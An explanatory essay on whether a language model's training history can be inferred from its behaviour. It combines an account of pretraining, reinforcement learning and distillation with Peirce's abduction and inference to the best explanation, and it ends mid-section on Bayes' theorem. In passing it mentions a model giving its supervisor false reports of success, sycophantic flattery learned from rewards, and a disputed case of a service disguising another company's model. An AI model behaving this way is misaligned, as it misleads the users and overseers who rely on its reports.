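# Can a model's training history be inferred from its observed behaviour?

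## What a training history is and what can be observed of a model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write their answers one word at a time. A model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Its training history is everything that produced those weights: the data and their order, the objectives and rewards, the stages of training, and any earlier model whose weights or outputs were used. Its behaviour is what it outputs for given inputs, including the probabilities where an outsider can read them.

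Anyone with an account can observe a model's behaviour, but developers rarely publish its full training history, so people infer the history from the behaviour. For example, they conclude that a news article was in the training data because the model recites it, or that a model is a copy because it calls itself by a rival's name. These inferences are not deductively valid, since something else could have produced the same output. Investigators still sometimes recover parts of a training history. How much they recover depends on what they ask and how much of the model they can see.

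### How a language model is made

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software works through an enormous amount of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use.

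The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gave an unusually full account of training in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models of different sizes. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The team's pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text generated by software. The team then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, examples of instruction following and records of models carrying out tasks with tools. Many developers call this step mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The step matters when inferring a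 model's training from its behaviour, because a habit that looks like the product of assistant training may predate it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One part of it is fine-tuning on examples, in which the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. The set of examples is large, though small compared with the pretraining data. The K2 Team fine-tuned its largest model on about 330 billion tokens.

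Training on preferences or rewards doesn't require anyone to write the right answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines the common version, in which people rank a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. People don't need to rank outputs when software can check the outcome. The K2 Team placed its models in environments such as a search engine or a simulated user and had a verifier score the result. A score doesn't show what in a response produced it, so incidental features that high-scoring responses share can become more common too.

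Some models also go through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for laboratories to make cheaper versions of their own models, and also as a way for competitors to take capabilities they did not develop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), that also applies the term to training on a teacher's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text.

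The order of these steps varies. Most developers fine-tune on examples first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. For its largest model, the K2 Team instead trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and then fine-tuned the result on examples. The team ended its smallest model's training with distillation from several teachers.

The stages also change the weights by different amounts. Pretraining turns random numbers into a working model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from before and after each later stage. Fine-tuning on examples left 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged. They suggest this is mainly because reinforcement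 learning tends to use text close to what the model already produces. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a stricter counting method and finds the same contrast, with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged after fine-tuning and 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning.

How many weights count as unchanged depends on the format they are stored in and on the threshold for a change. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before the stored number changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) set the threshold at one per cent of the normal spread of the weights in each block of the model, and no weight changed by that much in either of two reinforcement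 learning runs. Yet reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance substantially, so a large difference in behaviour is poor evidence of a large change in the weights. Distillation has no typical figure of its own. When it consists of fine-tuning on a teacher's text, the procedure is the same as for text from any other source.

### Four questions about the past

"How did they train this model?" is too broad to test, so investigators usually ask narrower questions, most of which fall into four categories.

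Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether a model's behaviour reveals that a particular text was used in training. They re-ran the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the data. Training once on a new document raised the probability the model assigned to it on average, but rarely by enough to identify that particular document as one that had been used. After the full official post-training recipe, 89 per cent of the average increase remained.

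One model can descend from another through its weights, its outputs, or both. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, built 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The resulting model has Qwen as its parent, through weights, and o1 as a teacher, through outputs. Outsiders know this because the researchers described it in a paper.

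A model's training history includes what its developer fine-tuned it to do. The K2 Team gave two of its smaller models a brief extra training stage to stop them from falling into repetitive loops, using pairs of outputs it had collected from the models' own looping. An outsider who received only the finished model would have to infer that aim from a fault that no longer appears, or appears less often.

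Training can give a model a habit that nobody intended to teach. The K2 Team attributes the looping to extensive training on long tasks, which small models tolerate badly, but nobody was trying to teach repetition. Evidence about the aim of a fine-tune therefore does not settle where a habit came from.

Answering one of these questions can help answer another. For instance, if a model began as a copy of another model's weights, its training history includes all of the original model's training data, even if the new model's developer never handled that data.

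### What an investigator can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into black-box (queries and answers only), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" (information about how the developer built and deployed it). A finer scale is more useful for questions about training.

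| Access | What the investigator has | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Outputs that somebody else chose to post | The prompt and the settings may be unknown, and so may the number of failed attempts |
| Queries | Outputs for inputs of the investigator's own choosing | Filters and hidden instructions can alter the answers |
| Word probabilities | The number the model gives to each possible next word | Some services do not return them |
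| Weights | The model itself, open to inspection, comparison and further training | They show the end state, after every stage has left its mark |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies from different points in training | Developers seldom share them |
| Developer's records | Data, code, logs and documentation | Mostly confidential, and sometimes only a summary |

The last row is not strictly a higher step than the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and the records as separate. For example, a court could obtain a list of training data without access to the model's weights.

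Queries are much more useful than published text, because the investigator can repeat a prompt and vary one thing at a time. But they still reach the model only through whatever the provider has put around it. *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) describes the case of Reflection 70B, which its maker announced in September 2024 as a leading open-source model with its own training technique. Within days, a user claimed that the online service was really Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added instructions and a filter that deleted the word "claude". If the claim was right, people who studied the service's answers were learning about Claude's training rather than Reflection 70B's.

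Many methods rely on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Given the input "The cat sat on the", for example, a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.40, "floor" 0.25 and "sofa" 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.25 over all other words. Someone who can only query the model sees one word per attempt, but someone with access to the probabilities can also score a text that the model would hardly ever produce, by feeding it in and reading off the probability of each word in turn. If three successive words get 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20, the model gives the sequence a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.04. Researchers normally average the natural logarithms of the word probabilities so that they can compare texts of different lengths. Here the average is about −1.07 per word.

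The experiment on OLMo 2 shows how precise this measurement has to be. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure to a document the model had not seen before raised the average by about 0.022. This is equivalent to multiplying each probability by about 1.022, so 0.40 becomes 0.409. An investigator who could only count how often two models output "mat" would need more than 20,000 answers from each to notice such a difference. An investigator who can read the probabilities can see the difference immediately, but not what caused it.

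How much access an outsider has to a model and its training records depends largely on the developer. Finlayson distinguishes fully open models such as OLMo, whose weights, data and training code are public; open-weight models such as Llama, whose data stay private; and closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can access only through text. The K2 Team's release is among the more complete, with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. Professional evaluators of the most capable models often have far less to work with. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often allow evaluators only to query the model, and that two outside organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators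 rarely if ever receive training data or even basic documentation of the training.

### What a model does and how it came to do it

A claim about a model's disposition describes what the model does, or would do, under certain conditions. One example is "In this test the model gives its supervisor a false report in three runs out of ten", which further runs can confirm or correct. "Its developer trained it to deceive" is a claim about past events, and further runs of the same test cannot confirm it, because the false reports could have other causes. Training may have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. The test's instructions may also have prompted the false reports, in which case the reports would reveal little about any particular stage of training.

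Examining a model's internals can show how it works without showing why training made it work that way. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, draws this distinction in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. For example, researchers may find a unit in the network that becomes active before French output, and find that raising its activity produces more French. They have then learned something about the mechanism, but not why training produced it.

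If a model has no disposition to recite a text, we also cannot safely infer that the text was absent from its training data. As Finlayson notes, models do not memorise every document they are trained on.

For many decisions, knowing a model's disposition is enough. A company choosing a model for customer service has good reason to reject one that invents refund policies, whatever the cause. Similarly, if evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities before release find that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, the model is dangerous regardless of where the ability came from.

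Rights holders, by contrast, have a complaint about past use of their material. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, wants to know about OpenAI's use of its articles, and a patient might want to know the same about a medical record. A model could have trained on such text even if it never reproduces it.

Developers who suspect copying also need to know the suspect model's training history, and the strongest evidence they cite often comes from sources other than its behaviour. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in February 2026, it pointed to over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said it had traced through IP addresses, request metadata and similar indicators. OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot that September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.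 Later press reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, rested largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions, as Finlayson does, that similar outputs alone would not prove this.

Auditors often start from a model's disposition and turn to its training history when they want to know who or what was responsible. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with access to a developer's records can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision about method. Researchers repairing a fault also have a practical reason to look for its source, since the source affects the remedy. If a model flatters its users because human raters preferred flattering answers, removing flattery from the pretraining text leaves in place the reward that taught the model to flatter.

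## Affirming the consequent and Peirce's account of abduction

Suppose a user notices that a chatbot praises whatever people show it, good or bad, and draws a conclusion about its training:

1. If training rewarded a model for flattery, the model flatters.
2. This model flatters.
3. So training rewarded this model for flattery.

Logicians write the form of this argument as "if P then Q; Q; therefore P". Here P is "training rewarded the model for flattery" and Q is "the model flatters". They call the form affirming the consequent because the second premise affirms Q, the consequent (the part after "then"). The form is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

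A counterexample shows that the inference is invalid. Suppose a reward for flattery always produces flattery, and a developer uses no rewards and only fine-tunes a model on sample answers that all happen to open with a compliment. The model flatters, so both premises are true, but the conclusion that it was rewarded for flattery is false. A hidden instruction from the provider to be warm and encouraging could have the same effect without any special training.

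The conditional rules out only a model that training rewarded for flattery but that does not flatter. Once the user has seen the model flatter, training may or may not have rewarded it for doing so, and the premises favour neither possibility.

### What "only if" would require

The argument becomes valid if we change its conditional premise to "a model flatters *only if* training rewarded it for flattery." Since this model flatters, it then follows that training rewarded it for flattery. The new premise makes the reward necessary for flattery, whereas the original made it only sufficient.

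The new premise is hard to establish. A hundred models that had such a reward and all flatter would support the original premise but not this one. To support "only if", an investigator has to look for models that flatter without such a reward and find none. A single such model would refute the premise. As a general claim about flattery, it is almost certainly false, because models learn from human writing, which is full of compliments.

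A developer can sometimes defend a narrower version of this inference by training a second copy of the model with the reward for flattery removed and everything else unchanged. If the second copy doesn't flatter, the reward was necessary for flattery under that training recipe. Outsiders can rarely run this comparison.

A more peculiar behaviour may be better evidence of a model's training history. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and logician, gave a comparable example in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878, reproduced by Project Gutenberg). Investigators have an anonymous note on a torn piece of paper, and they find another piece in a suspect's desk whose torn edge fits the note in all its irregularities. Two torn pieces are extremely unlikely to fit by accident, so such inferences are seldom wrong. Flattery is too common to be evidence of this kind,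 but the ability to complete a long random string that appears in only one company's files might be. Peirce still considered the step from the shape of the paper to its owner a bold one, and he specified that nobody else had access to the desk. Likewise, a model that completes the random string has evidently received it somehow, but the match doesn't identify who supplied it.

### Deduction, induction and hypothesis

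Peirce's 1878 paper also contains his early account of reasoning from effect to cause. He imagines entering a room with several bags of different kinds of beans and a handful of white beans on the table. He finds a bag that holds only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. He classifies this inference using three statements: a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Each kind of inference takes two statements as premises and concludes the third.

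| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | With flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Rewarding flattery produces it, and training rewarded this model for it, so the model flatters |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule | Training rewarded these models for flattery, and they flatter, so rewarding flattery produces it |
| Hypothesis | Rule and result | Case | Rewarding flattery produces it, and this model flatters, so training rewarded the model for it |

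Peirce later renamed hypothesis "abduction". In this early version it has the same form as affirming the consequent, and he called it "a weak kind of argument" that often lets us only surmise that its conclusion is true. But he thought its strength varied enormously. He noted that our belief that Napoleon existed is also a hypothesis, since we have not seen him and only infer his existence from documents and monuments.

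Peirce's 1878 paper partly explains why some of these inferences are stronger than others. He wrote that we adopt a hypothesis partly because the contrary hypothesis would probably have led to different results. The inference that Napoleon existed is strong because we would not expect so many documents about him if he hadn't. The inference that training rewarded this model for flattery is weaker, because the model might well flatter even without that reward. The guess about the beans would be weak for the same reason if half the bags in the room held only white ones.

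Peirce's distinction between induction and hypothesis also explains why collecting more conversations helps less than one might expect. Induction extends what we have observed to similar, unobserved cases. Someone who reads 1,000 conversations and finds flattery in 700 can infer by induction that the model is disposed to flatter in roughly 70 per cent of similar conversations. The reward used in training is a different kind of fact, which an outsider cannot observe directly, so any conclusion about it drawn from the flattery remains a hypothesis however many conversations the outsider reads.

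### The 1903 schema

Peirce was not satisfied with his early treatment of abduction. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), a manuscript hosted on FromThePage, he admitted that while writing a later paper he was so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was peculiar to abduction. His best-known account comes from the last of his Harvard lectures that same year, in a part published as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. The account has two premises and a conclusion.

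The opening premise is "The surprising fact, C, is observed". A fact is surprising only to someone who expected something else. Peirce wrote in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) that a phenomenon that fulfils our expectation teaches us nothing new, while a surprising one makes us feel the need of an idea that connects it with what we already know. If most chatbots flatter their users to some extent, flattery in one more chatbot needs no special explanation. It would be more surprising if the model praised a user's business plan despite an obvious arithmetical error, but pointed out the error as soon as the user said that a competitor had written the plan. This version of C is more useful because it describes what needs explaining, namely that the model can find the error but doesn't mention it to the plan's author.

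The second premise is "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course". A is the hypothesis that training rewarded the model for flattery. If A is true, answers that pleased the person asking received high scores, and reinforcement learning made such answers more common. We would then expect the model to praise the author and criticise the competitor. The premise can be true even if other hypotheses have the same consequence. An instruction to encourage users about their own work, or fine-tuning on sample answers by tactful writers, would also make this behaviour a matter of course.

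Peirce concludes only that "there is reason to suspect that A is true", not that A is true or even more likely than not. *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020) collects passages in which he went further and described the conclusion as a question. In a 1905 draft letter to the philosopher Victoria Welby, he proposed calling its grammatical mood "investigand", from the Latin for something to be investigated. The user who began with "training rewarded this model for flattery" would then end with "we should find out whether training rewarded this model for flattery", which the same evidence can support.

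### Deducing predictions and testing them

In Peirce's mature view, abduction is only the first of three stages of an inquiry. According to Bellucci and Pietarinen, the investigator next deduces what else would follow if the hypothesis were true, and then checks by experiment or observation whether those things happen. Peirce called this checking induction because the tested predictions are a sample of all those that the hypothesis implies.

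If a reward for flattery produced this model's habit, a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning should flatter less than the finished model. The habit should also persist without the provider's hidden instructions. A developer that kept its reward model could check whether that model scores a flattering answer higher than an equally accurate plain one. Checking whether the model flatters again tomorrow is a poor test, because every rival explanation also implies that it will.

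If the earlier checkpoint flatters just as much as the finished model, reinforcement learning did not create the habit. It may still have rewarded flattery, since training can reward something a model already does, but the user no longer has the original reason for suspecting this.

If a hypothesis strictly implies a prediction, the failure of the prediction refutes the hypothesis, by the valid form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P". But a reward usually makes a behaviour likely rather than certain, and Peirce warned in his 1878 paper that the argument doesn't carry over automatically to probabilities. For instance, suppose training rewarded 1,000 out of 1,010 models for flattery, and 900 of those 1,000 flatter while the ten unrewarded models don't. The reward usually works, yet most of the models that don't flatter (100 out of 110) received it.

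Peirce gave three rules for testing a hypothesis. The investigator should state it as a question before making the observations that test it, should not select the kind of prediction on which it is already known to do well, and should record failures as well as successes. He illustrated the danger of choosing evidence because it fits with a spoof argument that Napoleon was a mythical figure standing for the sun, based on a list of resemblances between them. Peirce commented that any two things resemble each other if we allow sufficiently obscure resemblances. Someone could make the same mistake with a chatbot by reading 500 conversations, picking out the compliments, apologies and exclamation marks because they fit a reward for pleasing people, and then treating the fit as evidence of that reward. A fairer test would fix the questions and the definition of flattery in advance, include subjects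 on which nobody has yet seen the model flatter, and report every result.

In *Lowell Lecture VII*, Peirce held that verified predictions never justify asserting a hypothesis absolutely, only subject to correction by later tests. He also required that tests be possible in principle, arguing in *Pragmatism — the Logic of Abduction*, another part of the last Harvard lecture, that a hypothesis is admissible only so far as experiment can verify it. This requirement excludes the hypothesis that training rewarded flattery in a way that could never make any difference to anything. It allows the hypothesis that training rewarded this model for flattery, even when the developer keeps its records secret, because the records or a repeated training run could count for or against it.

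### Choosing what to test first

Several hypotheses usually pass the schema, and investigators cannot test them all at once. Peirce's *Lowell Lecture VIII* names economy of "money, time, thought, and energy" as the leading consideration in abduction. How likely a hypothesis seems also matters, but mainly because it affects whether a test is worth the effort. Peirce said that if a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, he would reply that he hadn't time to make gold. He would put off that test because it would almost certainly waste effort.

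In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, a text of about 1901 that a blog reprinted in 2013, Peirce recommended examining the simplest admissible hypothesis first. One reason he gave is that its consequences are the easiest to deduce and compare with observation, so if it is wrong, we can eliminate it with the least effort. This rule is about the order of testing, and the hypothesis to test first may not be the most credible one.

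A hidden instruction is a good first explanation to test for the chatbot's flattery. If the developer also offers the model without the provider's instructions, anyone can ask both versions the same questions in an afternoon. An investigator may need unreleased checkpoints or a new training run to find out what effect a reward had.

The order of testing affects how long an investigation takes. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden instruction is responsible, a three-in-five chance that a reward is, and a one-in-five chance that something else is. Checking the instruction takes one hour, checking the reward takes 100, and the investigator stops as soon as a test identifies the cause. Starting with the instruction takes one hour, plus another 100 in four cases out of five, for an average of 81 hours. Starting with the reward takes 100 hours, plus one more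 in two cases out of five, for an average of 100.4. So it is better to start with the instruction, even though the reward is three times as likely to be the cause.

In the letter to Welby that Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, Peirce wrote that how much expense is worth incurring to answer a question depends on the advantage of knowing the answer. That advantage is small for a company that can choose another chatbot, but much larger for a developer that has to repair this one.

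### Is abduction just the fallacy again?

Peirce's schema for abduction moves from C, and from "if A then C", towards A. This is the form of affirming the consequent, so an obvious objection is that he only gave the fallacy a more respectable name. Peirce replied in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* by separating an argument's validity from its strength. The two coincide for deductions, which are valid only if their premises guarantee their conclusions. But a non-deductive argument can be weak and still perfectly logical, "provided it does not pretend to a strength that it does not possess". Peirce thought most fallacies were weak arguments, usually abductions, that someone had mistaken for stronger ones.

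On this view, the user who concludes that training rewarded the chatbot for flattery has noticed something worth investigating and then overstated it. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it defends abduction only as a way to identify reasonable suspicions. A hidden instruction and the sample answers are also reasonable suspicions, so the reply gives the user no reason to prefer the reward as the explanation.

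The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a different problem in 1958. Peirce described abduction as the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. But A already appears in the premise "if A were true, C would be a matter of course", so whoever uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Igor Douven sets out Frankfurt's criticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* (2025) and agrees with him on this point.

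Peirce had made the same observation. Right after the schema in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he wrote that nobody can infer A by abduction until its whole content is present in the premise. Earlier in the lecture, in the part published as *The Three Cotary Propositions*, he said that the abductive suggestion comes "like a flash" and is an act of very fallible insight. One way to reconcile these remarks is to say that insight supplies the hypothesis and the schema then gives a reason to take it seriously, though this does not explain where the idea comes from.

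This limits how useful the schema is for investigating a model. Suppose the flattery came through distillation from a flattering teacher model. A user who has never heard of distillation will not consider this, and nothing in the schema will suggest it. The user may carefully test whether a reward or a hidden instruction caused the flattery and never reach the right answer.

Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter that selects which existing ideas deserve testing. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, as Peirce accepted, and a filter that lets them all through is not much use. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven suggests a possible reply: making a fact "a matter of course" might mean explaining it satisfactorily, and only a handful of hypotheses may do that. For example, "training rewarded flattery, and it was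 raining at the time" implies the flattery as surely as the reward alone does, but the rain does not help explain it. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether this is what Peirce meant.

Another, simpler reply is that Peirce treated accounting for the facts as a necessary condition. In the sentence before the schema, he said that we cannot admit a hypothesis *unless* we suppose that it would account for at least some of the facts. Elsewhere he added other conditions, including that experiment must be able to test the hypothesis and that the test must be worth the resources it takes. Frankfurt's objection is therefore much stronger against the schema alone than against Peirce's whole method. Even the whole method gives no way to rank explanations by quality. Many philosophers now use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, which does require such a ranking, but Douven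 points out that Peirce never mentions a best explanation in his writings on abduction.

### What justifies abduction?

Because abduction can lead to false conclusions, we need a reason to rely on it even to choose what to investigate. Peirce's answer, as Bellucci and Pietarinen reconstruct it, starts from the claim that deduction, induction and abduction are fundamentally different kinds of reasoning, none of which reduces to the others. Scholars call this the autonomy thesis, a name that goes back to Tomis Kapitan and Jaakko Hintikka. If the thesis is true and there is no fourth kind of reasoning, then only an abduction can ultimately justify abduction, because any other justification would turn it into deduction or induction.

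Kapitan himself rejected the thesis. He argued that having a new idea is not an inference, and that recommending the idea for testing is practical reasoning, which ordinary deduction can handle. The flattery example fits this view quite well. Suppose we ought to run any easy test that could reveal an important fault, and that checking for a hidden instruction is such a test. It follows deductively that we ought to run it, though someone still has to show that the test is easy and that the fault is important.

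Peirce justified abduction by claiming that the human mind has some natural tendency to guess correctly about nature. K. T. Fann objected in *Peirce's Theory of Abduction* (1970) that this claim is itself a hypothesis, which we could reach only by abduction, so the argument is viciously circular. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that it is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. Peirce tested the claim like any other hypothesis, using the history of science as his sample, and scientists' guesses have turned out true often enough to support it. His fallback argument was that without abduction we would have to give up hope of learning anything beyond what we directly perceive.

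The appeal to history keeps the argument from being merely circular, since the record could have shown that scientists guess badly. But scientists' successful guesses are more likely to reach the textbooks than their failures, and Peirce's own rules require a count of both. A good record in physics or chemistry is also weak evidence of how well people guess the causes of a chatbot's habits, which they have studied for only a few years. A more relevant sample would consist of investigators' guesses about how developers trained their models, both right and wrong, checked against the developers' records.

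## Choosing between rival explanations

Peirce's schema leaves the user with several reasonable suspicions about why the chatbot flatters, and no way to rank them. Many philosophers now use a stronger rule, inference to the best explanation, named after a 1965 essay by Gilbert Harman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook version, in which one starts with some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, and infers that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true.

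Someone who follows this rule compares the suspected causes and believes one of them, instead of only deciding what to test. Astronomers reasoned this way in the nineteenth century, when Uranus departed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. The theory might have been false, but it had a long record of success, so John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier thought an undiscovered planet was a better explanation. Astronomers soon found Neptune.

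### Lipton's defence

The philosopher Peter Lipton helped develop this rule into a detailed theory. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) writes that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is the most probable, or the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. Advice to infer the likeliest explanation is sound but useless without a way to identify it. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

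An explanation can be very likely true and still explain almost nothing, as when someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". "The chatbot flatters because training gave it a tendency to flatter" has the same fault. For Lipton, a lovelier explanation covers more kinds of facts, covers them more precisely, describes a mechanism, or simplifies our picture of the world. Suppose the chatbot also abandons correct answers as soon as a user objects. A reward for pleasing people would explain both habits, and we know roughly how reinforcement learning would produce them.

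Lipton also argued that a good explanation often has to account for a contrast. His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a hospital where almost all the cases occurred in one of two maternity wards. Semmelweis could set aside any cause that affected both wards equally, such as an influence on the whole district. Medical students examined women only in the affected ward, and they went there straight from autopsies. He inferred that the students were carrying the infection, and the fever declined once they disinfected their hands.

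The same method applies to training. If the finished chatbot flatters and its base model doesn't, we need to explain that difference. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so that text alone is a poor explanation. Rewards given later in training or distillation would be better explanations.

Lipton admitted that it is unclear why the explanation that would give us the deepest understanding should also be the most likely to be true, though he thought the success of any other method of induction would be equally mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overestimated the probability of simple explanations. An explanation with a single cause may therefore seem more probable than it is.

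Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, objected more generally that a better explanation must be more informative, and that a more informative claim cannot be more probable. For example, "training rewarded flattery because human raters liked compliments" cannot be more probable than "training rewarded flattery", since the longer claim is false whenever the shorter one is. But the second point holds only when one claim includes the other. Neither "training rewarded flattery" nor "the model picked up flattery from a teacher" includes the other, so the more satisfying of them may well be the more probable.

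### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most influential objection, from 1989, is that we can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, add that even if the best explanation were generally true, we would still need a reason to think it was among those we had come up with. Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compared the mistake to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all we know is that he is the fastest miler in Britain.

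Finnur Dellsén, a philosopher who defends the objection, adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. The only explanations they consider are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very improbable, because the likely explanation is a mouse, which they never considered.

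One of Lipton's two replies was that scientists don't need a complete list of explanations, because they can compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. An investigator could compare "a reward caused the flattery" with "a reward did not cause the flattery". Dellsén answers in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that a bare negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was no break-in" doesn't explain either of them. Any hypothesis that explains the evidence at all would therefore beat its own negation, so doing so is little reason to believe it.

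Lipton's other reply was that scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept, so their rankings would be unreliable if those background theories were badly wrong. But scientists chose those theories in earlier comparisons, so if they rank reliably, the true theory must often have been among those they compared. Dellsén objects that "reliable" has two meanings here. Scientists may reliably prefer the theory that their evidence supports, but evidence can be misleading, so this doesn't show that their background theories are true. If "reliable" instead means that they generally prefer whichever theory is closer to the truth, van Fraassen has no reason to grant that they are reliable.

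Jonah Schupbach argued against this objection in 2014 on the grounds that bad input is not a flaw in the rule, since even valid deductions can lead to false conclusions from false premises. The missing cheese example is a good answer to this. Its premises are true, because the cheese did disappear and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered, but its conclusion is still improbable.

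I find Dellsén's answers convincing, which leaves the option of changing the rule.

 

Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed that we should infer the best explanation only if it is good enough. Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, notes that many philosophers have assumed this solves the problem, but there is no agreed test for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed a weaker conclusion, that the best candidate is closer to the truth than the others on the list. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps the stronger conclusion but allows us to draw it only once we have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry.

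Davey's condition suits questions about training quite well. A user who has considered only a reward is not yet allowed to make the inference, because a hidden instruction, sample answers and distillation are all easy to find out about. Kuipers's version is safer but often too weak to act on. Lipton pointed out that a doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than other drugs. A company deciding whether to accuse a competitor of copying its model likewise needs to know how likely it is that the competitor did so.

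### Alternatives nobody has conceived

A friend could have corrected the oversight about the missing mouse, but the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford is concerned with explanations that nobody at the time has thought of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues from the history of science that such explanations usually exist. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Newton's theory was later replaced by another that his contemporaries had not imagined. Stanford infers that if scientists have repeatedly been in this position, they are probably in it now.

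Philip Kitcher replies to worries about unknown rivals by saying that the critic should produce one, so that we can consider whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence. This is reasonable when the worry is only that a rival is logically possible. Stanford's argument is harder to dismiss because he offers a track record as evidence, but he concedes that this evidence is fallible, and other philosophers dispute how much it supports.

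It is also unclear how far the argument applies to language models. People design training procedures, and a developer's records can reveal a cause that outsiders missed, whereas physicists have no such records for the laws of motion. However, the list of possible causes changes quickly. Before ChatGPT existed, few people would have listed another company's chatbot among the likely sources of a model's conversational style. Developers also don't always know what their own training rewarded, so even they may leave the true cause off the list.

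### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Loveliness is hard to measure. If investigators can estimate how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, they can use Bayes' theorem, a result in probability theory, to calculate how much the evidence should change their beliefs. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

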